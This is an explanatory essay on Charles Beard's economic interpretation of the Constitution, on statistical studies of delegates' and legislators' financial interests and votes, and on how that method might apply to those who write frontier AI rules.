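# Tracing the economic interests of those who write AI rules: what Charles Beard's method can and cannot show

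## Beard's question and its counterpart in AI rules

The economic interpretation of the US Constitution is the theory that the property of the men who wrote and backed it helps to explain what they wrote. The American historian Charles Beard made the best-known case for it in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913). He searched old Treasury ledgers to find out what each delegate owned, then asked whether the new government made that kind of property safer or more valuable. People now ask a similar question about those who write the rules for artificial intelligence, some of whom run the companies that the rules would govern.

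### The United States in 1787

In 1787 the thirteen states formed a loose union under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Congress could borrow money but could not levy taxes. It had to ask the states for funds, and they often paid late or not in full, so interest on much of the debt from the War of Independence went unpaid for years. That debt consisted of public securities, certificates that Congress and the states had issued to lenders, suppliers and soldiers. Many of the original owners had sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash.

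In a letter that Beard reprints, Nicholas Gilman, a delegate from New Hampshire, wrote home in September 1787 that certificates were selling for two shillings and sixpence in the pound, an eighth of their face value. If the country got "an efficient Government," he expected the price to rise six or perhaps eight times, which would have brought it close to full value. Paying the creditors burdened other people. In western Massachusetts, indebted farmers rose against the state and marched on its armory. Salon (2011) describes this uprising, Shays' Rebellion, as a sign of how far ordinary people might go to resist regressive taxes and large payouts to investors.

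Congress called a convention in February 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation. State legislatures, rather than voters, chose the delegates, and every state except Rhode Island sent some. Fifty-five men attended in Philadelphia that summer. They instead wrote a new constitution, which gave Congress the power to tax and bound the new government to honor the old debts. Each state then held a convention to accept or reject it, and nine acceptances were enough to bring it into force. Beard estimated that about three-quarters of adult men did not vote for delegates to these state conventions, either because they were indifferent or because property qualifications shut them out.

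### Beard and his thesis

Beard (1874–1948) taught politics at Columbia University and became a leader of the Progressive historians, who looked for conflicts between economic groups behind American political history. He argued that four groups secured the Constitution's adoption, all of which had done badly under the Articles of Confederation: people with money to lend, holders of public securities, manufacturers, and those in trade and shipping. Small farmers and debtors made up most of the opposition. Beard called the supporters' movable wealth "personalty" and landed wealth "realty".

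Beard's method was collective biography, which means gathering the same facts about every member of a group to explain what the group did. *Lionizing the Beard*, in Commonplace, describes a seventy-eight-page chapter at the center of his book that goes through the delegates and their economic interests. Ideally, Beard wanted an "economic biography" of everyone connected with framing and adopting the Constitution, perhaps 160,000 men, listing their land, slaves, loans, ships and securities. If men with the same amounts of the same property split evenly over the Constitution, the economic explanation would fail. If nearly all the merchants, lenders and security holders stood on one side, and most of the opposition came from farmers and debtors, he thought the case would be pretty well proved. He conceded that nobody could collect all these facts and claimed only a "reasonable presumption" from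 the ones he had.

It is harder to tell how Beard thought property influenced its owners. In the chapter on the delegates, he denies trying to show that they made the Constitution for their personal benefit. He asks only whether they represented groups whose interests they understood through owning the same kinds of property. But his opening chapter says that the "direct, impelling motive" was the economic advantage that the beneficiaries expected for themselves first. A man who owns securities may notice creditors' troubles sooner than a farmer does, and he may also want the money. A record of his holdings is consistent with both explanations, so showing that he acted for the money takes other evidence.

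Beard took a milder line in his introduction to the 1935 edition. He pointed out that he had called the book "an" economic interpretation, not "the" only one, and he passed no judgment on whether security holders had behaved badly. According to White's *Charles Beard & Progressive Legal Historiography*, historians for several decades regarded his claim as the best explanation of the framers' motives. Its reputation then fell so far that Graber (2014), in *Beard & Uber-Beard*, puts its present standing among scholars at about the level of alchemy. The comparison is fair for the thesis that the framers wrote the Constitution to get rich, but rather harsh on the narrower idea that their property had some influence on it, which later statistical work has partly revived.

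### Who writes the rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers are those who make them. Rules for frontier AI cover matters such as what developers must test and disclose, who pays when a model causes harm, and whether anyone can stop a release. In the United States, no single convention writes these rules.

Congress has produced several drafts of AI legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption means that a federal law or order displaces state laws on the same subject. Senate negotiators were working on a text that would also override state AI laws. It would put a duty of care on AI companies,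 meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The White House can move faster, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110, replaced it with the deregulatory Order 14179, and turned the federal body that evaluates models from a safety institute into a center with a different remit. Advisers, as the term is used here, are people who help shape a rule from outside the legislature and the companies. They include aides who work on executive orders, members of expert panels, and specialists whom a bill's sponsor consults. An adviser without a vote may still supply the definition or threshold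 that determines which companies a rule covers.

Federal agencies write more detailed rules under laws passed by Congress. They usually have to publish a proposal, invite written comments from the public, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Earlier scholars had warned that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage in this process by submitting large volumes of technical information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that, at equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups, and that universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law.

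Comments are only one way developers can influence AI rules, and probably not the most important. Developers also lobby. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Developers also write some rules for themselves as voluntary commitments, including the September 2026 White House accord that President Trump called "almost like a constitution".

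### Why people ask Beard's question about AI

Trump's remark, from CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), is a loose comparison, but there are better reasons to think of Beard. Lawmakers who know they do not understand the technology turn to those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have interests of their own. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

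The sums are also very large. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, connect a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares to the November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Share prices fall for many reasons, and we cannot isolate one from a few days of trading. But if the connection is even partly right, a change in who writes the rules can change the value of people's holdings before any new rules are drafted.

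The comparison with Beard is an analytical device and does not imply that an AI bill resembles a constitution or that today's officials think like the framers. No published study appears to have applied his full method to AI rules, which would mean listing the property of everyone who helped shape a rule and checking it against the side each person took. Among the nearest studies, Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about industry influence, and Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organization, which shows little about what any one commenter owned.

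### The four links

An economic explanation of a rule has to connect four things.

| Link | Meaning | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Anything a person owns or is owed whose value a rule could change, such as shares, bonds, land, a salary or a grant | Property records, financial disclosures |
| Expected gain | The change in a holding's value that its owner could foresee from the rule at the time of drafting | Prices, letters, economic theory |
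| Position | What a person or company publicly asks for, votes for or signs | Recorded votes, public statements |
| Outcome | The text finally adopted and its effects, whatever any one drafter wanted | Comparisons of requests, drafts and final texts |

Benjamin Franklin's war loan shows that having a financial interest in a rule does not prove a motive for supporting it. Franklin had lent the old Congress £3,000 and held certificates that promised 6 percent interest. In February 1788 he wrote that he had received no interest for several years and could sell the principal for only a sixth of its value, but that "we hope and believe they will mend" under the new Constitution. He had signed the Constitution five months earlier and foresaw a gain of up to £2,500 on his certificates, but these facts do not establish that he signed because of them. He was 81 and, by Beard's figure, worth about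 $150,000. He told the Convention that he accepted the document with all its faults because he doubted that another convention could produce a better one.

Franklin's signature does not explain the outcome either, since dozens of other men had to agree on the text. He died in 1790, before the new government's plan for funding the old debt took effect. Beard wrote in 1913 that Franklin seemed to own no public securities, and corrected himself in 1935 after another historian showed him the letter. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts was owed about $3,500 a year in interest on his securities, a good deal more than Franklin was, but he opposed ratification.

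Even if holdings and positions line up across a whole group, a confounder, or third factor, may be shaping both. A Boston merchant might have owned securities because people traded them in his city, and wanted a stronger national government because British restrictions were hurting his port. His securities would then correlate with his vote without causing it. Beard's critic Theodore Clarke Smith described the whole struggle as one between sections of the country, with national-minded men on one side and local-minded men on the other. Beard replied that a "section" may itself be a set of economic arrangements, and that somebody ought to explain how some men came to be national-minded. This is a good reply, but if region worked through trade, the explanation remains economic while the securities, Beard's most original evidence, matter less.

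The same problem arises with AI, where belief may be the more troublesome confounder. Someone who expects the technology to transform the world may, for that reason, both take a job and shares at a developer and hold strong views about regulation. Financial disclosures would show the shares but not the expectation that led to them.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Wei and colleagues call a case capture only if the policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Influence alone is not enough, because regulators need some of what companies know. A match between a company's wishes and the final text does not prove capture either, since legislators may have wanted the same thing anyway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier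 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

This makes capture harder to show than anything Beard set out to show. Showing it requires all four links and a judgment about what the public interest was. In the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of the experts worried about industry influence but did not believe American AI policy had been captured at that point.

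Another difficulty is that a developer can face this accusation whether it asks for regulation or fights it. In the classic theory, established companies seek strict rules that keep out new competitors, but most of the experts in these interviews feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. To check the accusation, someone has to work out which rule would raise the value of the developer's holdings, preferably before looking at what the developer asked for.

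Researchers can use vote statistics to help account for confounders by comparing people from similar places who owned different things, but only if the records include the confounding factor. Experiments have an advantage because researchers can assign financial stakes at random. They can't do that for the Philadelphia Convention or a Senate negotiation, so evidence on real rules has to come mostly from records of what people owned and did.

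## Statistical studies of the votes at the Convention

Beard's lists of property cannot separate the effect of a merchant's securities on his vote from the effect of living in a port city. In the 1980s the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt restated Beard's claim in a form they could test with a regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other measured factors constant. For the Convention, a regression can estimate how much more likely delegates who held public securities were to vote for a stronger national government than otherwise similar delegates who held none.

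In *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, published seventy-one years after Beard's book, McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984) called their paper the first rigorous statistical test of the issue. They were arguing against historians who had largely abandoned Beard's thesis, partly because of Forrest McDonald's *We the People* (1958). McDonald had tallied the delegates' property again and found no measurable relationship between particular interests and votes at Philadelphia. To check this with a regression, McGuire and Ohsfeldt needed to know how each delegate had voted, but the Convention's secretary had not recorded individual votes.

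### Working out how each delegate voted

The Convention met in secret and voted by state. A majority of each delegation decided its state's vote, and a tie left the state "divided". A motion passed if more states voted yes than no. The official journal and James Madison's notes give the states' votes but rarely those of individual delegates.

McDonald worked out delegates' individual positions on sixteen roll-call votes, meaning votes for which each member's or delegation's choice is recorded or can be inferred. Gelman (2012), in *Searching for a Silent Majority at the Constitutional Convention of 1787*, calls them the "McDonald 16". Most concern setting up a national government, and none concerns slavery. They are a small and rather odd sample of the Convention's 569 recorded votes, yet statistical studies of the delegates relied on them for more than twenty years.

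*The Power of the Lower South* (Dougherty and Bakker 2014) describes how researchers now make these inferences. They start with attendance and the majority rule. If a state had two delegates present and voted yes, both must have voted yes. They also count anyone who proposed or seconded a motion as a yes. Next they look for statements in debates, letters and speeches. Finally they recheck the attendance records to see whether the positions they have found determine any others.

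Maryland's vote on protecting the slave trade until 1808 shows how individual delegates' votes can be inferred. Luther Martin later told his state's assembly that he had voted against the clause, and his remarks in the debate fit that account. Maryland voted yes. Its delegate John Mercer was absent, which left Martin and three others. If one of the three had joined Martin, the delegation would have tied, so all three must have voted yes. This deduction fails if Martin misreported his own vote.

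Dougherty and Heckelman (2009), in *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787*, recovered votes for an average of 60 percent of the delegates present, or about 25 of 42 per motion. Their larger data set, *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls* (2016), contains 5,121 positions on 620 motions, or about eight per motion. For the smaller set, they assumed that a delegate held the same view on an issue throughout his career, so they could use evidence from other years. For the larger one, they allowed for delegates changing their minds and used only evidence they could tie to a particular vote. The second rule is safer, but it leaves most delegates' positions unknown.

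The gaps are also systematic. Dougherty and Bakker used 397 roll calls from the larger project and had more than 200 inferred votes for each of five delegates. They had to leave out thirteen others, for whom they had ten or fewer votes each. Frequent speakers left more evidence of how they voted. Gelman found that men with more extreme views, particularly those who wanted a strong national government, took more part in debate, so the known votes probably overrepresent them.

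Some of McDonald's entries look like guesses. No more than 40 delegates attended on a typical day, but McGuire and Ohsfeldt's analysis covered up to 53 delegates per vote, including positions for those who were absent. According to Gelman, later researchers also believed that McDonald had assumed a delegate voted with his state unless there was specific evidence against it. McGuire and Ohsfeldt found wrong totals in two of the sixteen votes and used them anyway.

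Random mistakes of this kind make a real pattern look weaker. Suppose 69 percent of one group and 50 percent of another voted yes, and researchers get one vote in ten wrong. The first group will appear to have voted yes 65 percent of the time, and the second will still appear at 50. Assuming that men voted with their states is worse, because it makes delegates from the same state look more alike than they were. Anything that differs between states, such as the number of enslaved people, will then seem to explain individual votes that the researcher filled in from the state's vote.

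### How logit regression works

Most of these studies use logit regression, a method for outcomes with two possible values, such as yes and no. An ordinary regression fits a straight line, which can give a delegate a 110 percent chance of voting yes. Logit avoids this by working with odds, the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. It assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds is a simple sum:

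ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + ...

Here P is the probability that a delegate votes yes. Each X records a fact about him, for instance 1 if he holds securities and 0 if not. Each b is a coefficient, the change in the log odds of a yes vote when its X increases by one and the other X's stay the same. A computer searches for the values of a and the b's that make the actual votes most probable.

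If delegates without securities vote yes on a hypothetical motion half the time, their odds are 1 to 1, and a is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. If the coefficient on holding securities is 0.8, holders have odds of e^0.8, or about 2.23 to 1, and their probability of voting yes is 2.23 / 3.23, or 69 percent. The same coefficient makes less difference on a lopsided motion. If non-holders vote yes 90 percent of the time, holders do so 95 percent of the time.

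If there are twenty delegates in each group, a gap between 50 and 69 percent amounts to about ten yes votes among the non-holders and fourteen among the holders. If we shuffled those 24 yes votes at random among the forty men, a gap of at least four votes in either direction would turn up about a third of the time. Economists usually call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time, so the gap in this example is not significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient, a standard measure of its uncertainty, runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.1. If we keep the non-holders at 50 percent, that means the share of holders voting yes could be anywhere from 38 to 89 percent. To make a gap of this size significant, we would need about 52 delegates in each group, but only 55 men attended the Convention.

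Suppose that fifteen of the twenty holders live in ports, compared with five of the non-holders. Delegates from ports vote yes 80 percent of the time and inland delegates 40 percent, whether or not they own securities. The holders then cast fourteen yes votes (twelve from ports and two from inland) and the non-holders ten (four and six). The gap is the same as before, even though securities had no effect on the votes. If researchers add a control variable for living in a port, the regression compares holders with non-holders within each kind of place, and the coefficient on securities drops to zero. This works only if both kinds of place contain both kinds of delegate. If every holder lived in a port and every non-holder lived inland, no calculation could separate the effect of securities from the effect of location.

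### The first regressions

In their 1984 paper, McGuire and Ohsfeldt reported preliminary results on delegates at Philadelphia and at the state conventions that ratified the Constitution. They took the property data largely from McDonald and from historians who had corrected him. They found significant voting patterns related to economic interests, and the division was generally the one Beard had described. Slaveholders, however, opposed the Constitution when other economic interests were held constant. Beard had recognized that slaveholders might fear national laws against slavery or in favor of northern shipping, but he expected their other financial interests, and their wish for a government able to put down revolts, to outweigh this fear.

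Two years later, McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1986) published a fuller study of Philadelphia, *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues*, using the McDonald 16. They recorded each delegate's economic interests, main occupation, war rank, experience in the Continental Congress, and distance from home to navigable water, a rough guide to how commercial the area was. For his constituents, they used the state's average wealth, public debt, slave population and the ancestry of its people. Delegates who owned slaves, or who represented slaveowning constituents, were more likely to oppose measures that favored a national form of government.

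They tried more than twenty combinations of variables for each vote, and the signs of the significant coefficients generally stayed the same, except on the last three issues. This consistency eases the concern that they chose the combination whose results they liked. It does less to address the risk of chance findings among so many coefficients. Ten variables and sixteen votes would give 160 coefficients, and about eight would pass the 5 percent test even if none of the variables affected the votes. The evidence that an interest mattered is much stronger when its effect has the same direction on several related votes than when it appears on only one.

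McGuire and Ohsfeldt also acknowledge in their 1986 paper that delegates may have voted strategically. A delegate might support a clause he disliked because someone had promised him a vote on another. Historians suspect that South Carolina and Connecticut made such a trade, in which one side got protection for the slave trade and the other got its way on whether shipping laws would need a two-thirds majority. McGuire and Ohsfeldt knew of only one attempt to estimate vote trading statistically, and they thought its method dubious. If the two states did trade votes, a researcher running a regression on either clause would mistake some of the votes for direct evidence of what the delegates wanted from it.

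The state ratifying conventions are better evidence in this respect, because delegates voted for or against the whole document and had less reason to trade votes. McGuire's book *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003) covers both the Philadelphia Convention and ratification, and Gelman reports that economic interests again predicted votes better than ideological motives did. The ratifying conventions also had far more delegates, so this evidence does not depend on 53 men and sixteen reconstructed votes.

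### A delegate's own property and his constituents' interests

A South Carolina planter who voted to protect the slave trade may have been guarding his own wealth, or he may have been doing what the people who sent him wanted. Both would count as economic explanations, but only the first involves his personal holdings, and it is what people usually mean when they accuse a lawmaker of self-interest.

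McGuire and Ohsfeldt included both the delegates' own interests and their constituents' interests in their model, and warned that the two probably coincided in many cases. Separating them requires delegates whose property differed from their neighbors', such as a man without slaves from a slaveholding district, and there were few such delegates. It is also unclear who the constituents were. State legislatures chose the delegates, so the constituents might be the legislators, all the citizens of the state, or the people who lived near the delegate.

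The data are also more detailed for delegates than for their constituents. Historians had researched each delegate's property individually. For constituents, McGuire and Ohsfeldt used estimates of state wealth from 1774 and figures for state debt from 1793, because they had nothing consistent for 1787. They had no county wealth estimates for New Hampshire or Georgia, so they used regional averages. They admitted that the debt variable "leaves much to be desired". Only twelve states sent delegates, so a state-level variable has at most twelve different values, however many votes the researcher adds.

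Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, reanalyzed the same sixteen votes to test whether earlier findings held up. They ran a baseline regression close to those in earlier studies, then dropped delegates who had been absent and inferred the votes again from primary sources. They also tried different subsets of the votes and rebuilt the constituency variables to include districts within states. Delegates' personal interests still mattered, but their constituents' interests mattered less than earlier studies had claimed. According to Gelman, ancestry and other demographic factors became less important once the unconfirmed votes were removed.

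That is what we would expect if McDonald had filled in votes from the states' positions, because the guesses would have exaggerated the influence of state characteristics. It is also the best statistical result for Beard, since the effect of delegates' personal interests remained when the data improved. But if a delegate's securities are a good guide to what his neighbors owned, and the researcher has only a crude measure of the neighbors' property, the regression will attribute some of the neighbors' influence to the delegate's securities. In a summary that *Economic Interests and the Drafting of the US Constitution* (2011) reprints, McGuire writes that the framers' personal interests, "as well as constituents' interests", played an important role in drafting.

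### Specific clauses and the overall design

The broadest finding in McGuire's book is that personal interests mattered more for specific clauses than for the Constitution's overall design. Sobel (2004), an economist who reviewed the book favorably, lists debt holdings, slave ownership and how commercial a delegate's home area was as significant correlates of behavior. He stresses that these worked "at the margin", alongside political philosophy and many other factors. A marginal effect shifts the probability of a vote, as in the move from 50 to 69 percent above, and it can be real even if most votes remain unexplained.

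The usual explanation for McGuire's finding is that delegates could estimate their expected gain more easily for some rules than for others. Southern exports per person were roughly twice those of the North, and South Carolina and Georgia grew rice and indigo largely for sale abroad. A planter there could estimate fairly well what a tax on exports would cost him, so he had a clear reason to want a clause forbidding one. He would have found it much harder to predict how a second legislative chamber would affect him. That depended on who sat in it and on laws nobody had yet proposed, over decades in which he might sell the land or his children might move to a city. If he could not tell which design would make him richer, he had little economic reason to vote for one over the other.

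The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. Sobel takes McGuire's results to show that no real constitution meets this condition, because its designers' interests will always shape it. He is right that the framers knew their own places in society, but McGuire's finding also suggests that they came closer to Rawls's condition when voting on general arrangements than when voting on export taxes.

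The weak result for overall design might reflect who was in the room more than what they could foresee, and nobody has ruled this out. Regression can explain votes only where delegates disagreed, and few delegates wanted to keep the old system. Two of New York's three delegates opposed changing how the states were represented, and they left on July 10. If nearly everyone who stayed agreed that the national government should be stronger, there would be few differences on that question for property to explain.

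The McDonald 16 are a miscellaneous collection, so Heckelman and Dougherty (2010), in *Personalty interests at the Constitutional Convention*, inferred votes on currency and public debt. Beard cared most about this subject, so it is the best place to look for an effect on specific clauses. Owners of personalty, or movable wealth, should have had the clearest stake in these votes. Heckelman and Dougherty found little support for a narrow version of Beard's thesis, in which all the personalty groups vote as one bloc and back the Constitution. They found some support for a broader version, in which both personalty and realty, or landed wealth, affected votes at the margin.

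This result is disappointing for Beard but limited, because the 28-motion data set contains only four votes on debt and currency. With about 25 known positions on each, even a fairly large effect could go undetected. The paper does weaken the idea of a single creditors' party. A merchant, a lender and a holder of old certificates all owned movable property, but a given clause could be worth different amounts to each of them.

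Pope and Treier (2015), in *Voting for a founding*, disagree more directly with McGuire. They studied the first two months of the Convention, when delegates argued about the basic plan, and combined the votes of all the state delegations with the available votes of individual delegates. They sorted the debates into three dimensions: representation, the design of national institutions, and federalism (the division of power between the nation and the states). After controlling for cultural and ideological factors, they concluded that economic interests strongly influenced the "deep structure" of the voting, though particular interests mattered only on certain dimensions.

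These are questions of overall design, where McGuire found personal interests weaker. The two results may be easier to reconcile than they look, since Pope and Treier considered various economic interests, and a delegate from a large state could foresee quite well that seats in proportion to population would help his state without knowing what would happen to his own certificates. On this reading, a general rule can have predictable winners among states and regions even when its effect on any one man's property is unclear. That seems the most likely answer to claims for either side, but nobody has tested it by analyzing both sets of interests on the same votes.

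### All the roll calls

An analysis of sixteen votes can mislead because of which votes were chosen. Heckelman and Dougherty (2013), in *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, therefore built a data set of more than 600 roll calls and used it to place the delegates on a single scale, with those who voted alike close together. They then tried to explain these positions with facts about the delegates and their constituents.

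An abstract of *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (Blackman 2011), apparently from an earlier draft, links a delegate's place on the scale to his type of political experience (judicial, executive or legislative), his ownership of slaves and of private bank securities, and how far his state had met Congress's requests for money. It also reports that state-specific factors did not primarily define the scale, contrary to a common view of the Convention. Slaves and bank securities were both forms of property, so these results support an economic interpretation, though not quite Beard's. His case centered on public securities, which the abstract does not mention.

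Dougherty and Bakker found that two dimensions fit the votes better than one. The first runs from delegates who wanted to protect the states, such as Martin, to nationalists such as Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The second mostly separates North from South. Together they put delegates on the correct side of a vote 92.6 percent of the time. Elbridge Gerry, the large security holder who opposed ratification, is on the states' side. The researchers calculated each man's position from these same votes, so the good fit is not evidence that nationalism caused them.

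The larger body of votes also helps explain two findings about slavery that seem to conflict. McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that slaveholders voted against national power. But Pope and Treier, in *Founding Factions*, describe three factions at the Convention and argue that an alliance between the main reformers and the slave interests helped create a stronger national government. Both could be right, because the southern delegates' position changed over the summer.

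*The Effects of the Great Compromise on the Constitutional Convention of 1787* (Dougherty and Hitefield 2023) compares votes before and after July 16, when the delegates agreed to give every state an equal vote in the Senate. Southerners had expected their growing population to give them control of a Congress with proportional representation. Equal votes in the Senate instead gave the North an advantage of eight states to five. After the compromise, southern states became more likely to support weakening the national government. Their delegates owned the same land and slaves as in June, but they could expect less from national power.

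Votes on revenue bills reversed even more abruptly. Ten days before the compromise, Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware and Maryland voted that such bills should begin only in the House. On August 13 they voted against a proposal with the same wording, because by then the small states had an equal voice in the Senate. Virginia switched the other way. A study that used only one of these votes would misrepresent what the delegates consistently wanted, and more data on their property would not correct the error.

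Researchers also have to judge what each motion would have done. Dougherty and Hitefield had two graduate students independently judge whether motions strengthened or weakened the national government, the House or the Senate. The students initially agreed on at least 72 percent of the codes in each category, and discussion or the senior author settled the rest. That is decent agreement for work of this kind, but it means that up to 28 percent of the codes in a category were open to dispute before anyone considered the delegates' property.

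### From a delegate's vote to the text

One delegate's economic interest affects the adopted text less than it affects his own vote. Suppose each member of a three-man delegation votes yes half the time. If one of them acquires securities and his probability of voting yes rises to 69 percent, the chance that the state votes yes rises only from 50 to about 60 percent. If all three acquire them, it reaches 77 percent. The text changes only if the state's vote also changes the result among the eleven or so states voting.

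Voting by state could have distorted the results, since a motion could have the support of most delegates and still lose most of the states. Carlsen and Heckelman (2016) used delegates' estimated positions to calculate that only 16 of 398 outcomes, about 4 percent, would have changed if each delegate had cast his own vote. Voting by state therefore seems to have had little effect on the outcomes. Neither their calculation nor the regressions above establish how many outcomes would have changed if the delegates had owned different assets.

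### What the controls can and cannot remove

The studies all find that some kinds of property were associated with some votes, after allowing for other measured differences. None supports the claim that a united bloc of security holders wrote the Constitution for profit. They differ on how much constituents mattered, which holdings mattered most and whether the effect extended to the Constitution's basic design. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because all of them study the same 55 or so men, several use the same sixteen votes, and two pairs of authors, McGuire with Ohsfeldt and Heckelman with Dougherty, did most of the research.

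Controls work best for measured factors that vary among otherwise similar delegates, such as war service. Congress had paid soldiers with certificates, and officers had seen how badly it supplied the army. Service could therefore have left a man with both securities and a wish for a stronger government, even if the securities never influenced his vote. McGuire and Ohsfeldt included war rank, so they could compare men with similar service.

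Belief is much harder to control for. In 1984 McGuire and Ohsfeldt acknowledged that their stand-ins for political philosophy might not represent it very well, and that economic interests might be too closely tied to philosophy to separate the two. A better measure of belief would not fully solve the problem. If owning certificates made a delegate more nationalist, holding his nationalism constant would remove part of the influence Beard was looking for. But if he was a nationalist before he owned them, leaving out his nationalism would attribute to his certificates a vote he would have cast anyway.

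A list of what each delegate owned does not show whether he formed his views before or after he invested, which could help determine whether one led to the other. A delegate who already wanted a stronger government for other reasons might have bought certificates while they were cheap because he expected that government to honor the debt. To find out which came first, a historian would need the date he bought the certificates and something he had written before then.

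## Studies of modern officials and experts with money at stake

Congress now produces much of the evidence that Beard had to search for. Since 1978 federal law has required members to list their investments every year, and clerks record how each member votes. Researchers can compare a lawmaker's investments at the time of a vote with those he held a few years earlier, which is rarely possible for the delegates at Philadelphia. The records don't show why he bought them. Some experimenters have avoided that problem by handing out the holdings themselves.

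### Bank shares and the 2008 bailout

In September 2008, with large banks failing, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to support financial institutions. The House rejected the plan on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell sharply, and four days later the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) compares the 126 representatives who had money in banks or life insurers that year with the roughly 300 who did not.

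Tahoun and van Lent's regressions controlled for party, ideology, campaign donations from banks and local opposition to a bailout, among other things. On the first vote, investors had a 67 percent predicted probability of voting yes, against 41 percent for everyone else. On the second vote, the figures were 73 and 54 percent. The researchers also matched investors with non-investors from the same party who had similar donations and faced similar opposition at home, which cut the gap on the first vote to about 12 percentage points. That is still large, but it probably did not change the result of either vote, because 12 points across 126 people is about 15 votes, and both results would have been the same with 15 fewer yes votes.

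A lawmaker with bank shares might have voted yes to protect them. But he might also have grasped the danger sooner because he was watching his portfolio shrink, or have bought the shares because he already thought banks were vital to the economy. Tahoun and van Lent tried to separate these explanations in several ways. They looked at 56 representatives who had owned financial shares at some point since 2004 but had none by January 2008. If a general belief in banks explained the votes, these former investors should also have leaned towards yes, but they did not do so to any significant degree. However, they may have sold their shares because they had lost faith in banks, which weakens this test. Tahoun and van Lent also found no consistent link between financial shares and seven votes from 2007 on other subjects, including a trade agreement.

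One test used spouses' retirement plans, because lawmakers choose their own shares but have little control over how a spouse's plan performs in a given year. Among 84 representatives whose spouses had such plans, those whose spouses reported a loss for 2008 had about a 23 percent higher predicted probability of supporting the first bill. Belief in banks can't easily explain this, but information still could, since a family also learns from a shrinking pension that something is badly wrong. The data also look odd. The average plan reportedly gained 12 percent in a year when the US stock market lost more than a third of its value, so some of the "returns" may include new contributions. Tahoun and van Lent concede that none of their tests fully separates the explanations, and that doing so would require randomly assigning assets to politicians.

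### Other votes, and other ways to read them

Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, covered more votes and found smaller effects. They coded over 100,000 assets from House members' disclosure forms and analyzed five votes: a 1999 law that let banks and insurers merge, a 2000 law that loosened the rules on derivatives, both bailout votes, and a December 2008 rescue of carmakers. For each vote, they compared members who owned none of the relevant shares with members whose proportion of such shares was one standard deviation above average, a high but not extreme level. The members with shares were 1.1 percentage points more likely to support the merger law, 5 points more likely to support each version of the bailout, and 8 points more likely to support the carmaker rescue. Owning bank shares was not significantly linked to votes on the derivatives law.

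Of Peterson and Grose's four results, only the one on carmakers is significant at the 5 percent level under the usual two-sided test. The significance levels they report fit a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the direction they predicted. Their bailout measure is also strange, because it counts shares in companies that had already failed or restructured, such as Lehman Brothers. Lawmakers who held these shares had lost money but probably had little to gain from the bill, so a link between such shares and a yes vote fits the information explanation at least as well as the financial one.

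Peterson and Grose left out the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the 2008 crisis, because members voted almost entirely along party lines. They expect personal finances to matter mostly when party leaders let members vote as they like. If so, studies of this kind cover the votes where an effect is easiest to find, and their results will exaggerate how much members' holdings matter to legislation in general.

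Other evidence suggests that investing changes lawmakers' votes even when they have nothing to gain. Amiram, Chircop and Kröchert, in *Do Financial Investment Decisions Affect Individuals' Non-Financial Decisions?*, studied members of Congress from 2004 to 2014. After members began buying shares in public companies, they broke with their party more often on bills about how government agencies run, which would not have made them richer. Brad Miller of North Carolina had never broken with his party on such bills in the years studied before he invested. In 2008 he backed a bill requiring agencies to choose their inspectors general for skills such as auditing, much as companies choose auditors. In another test, members who owned shares in firms based in counties hit by natural disasters broke with their party more often on housing bills. Amiram and colleagues think that members had learned something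 from following their investments. Members chose when to start investing, so something else may explain both that choice and the change in their votes. The disaster result is stronger evidence because members could not have chosen their shares knowing where disasters would strike.

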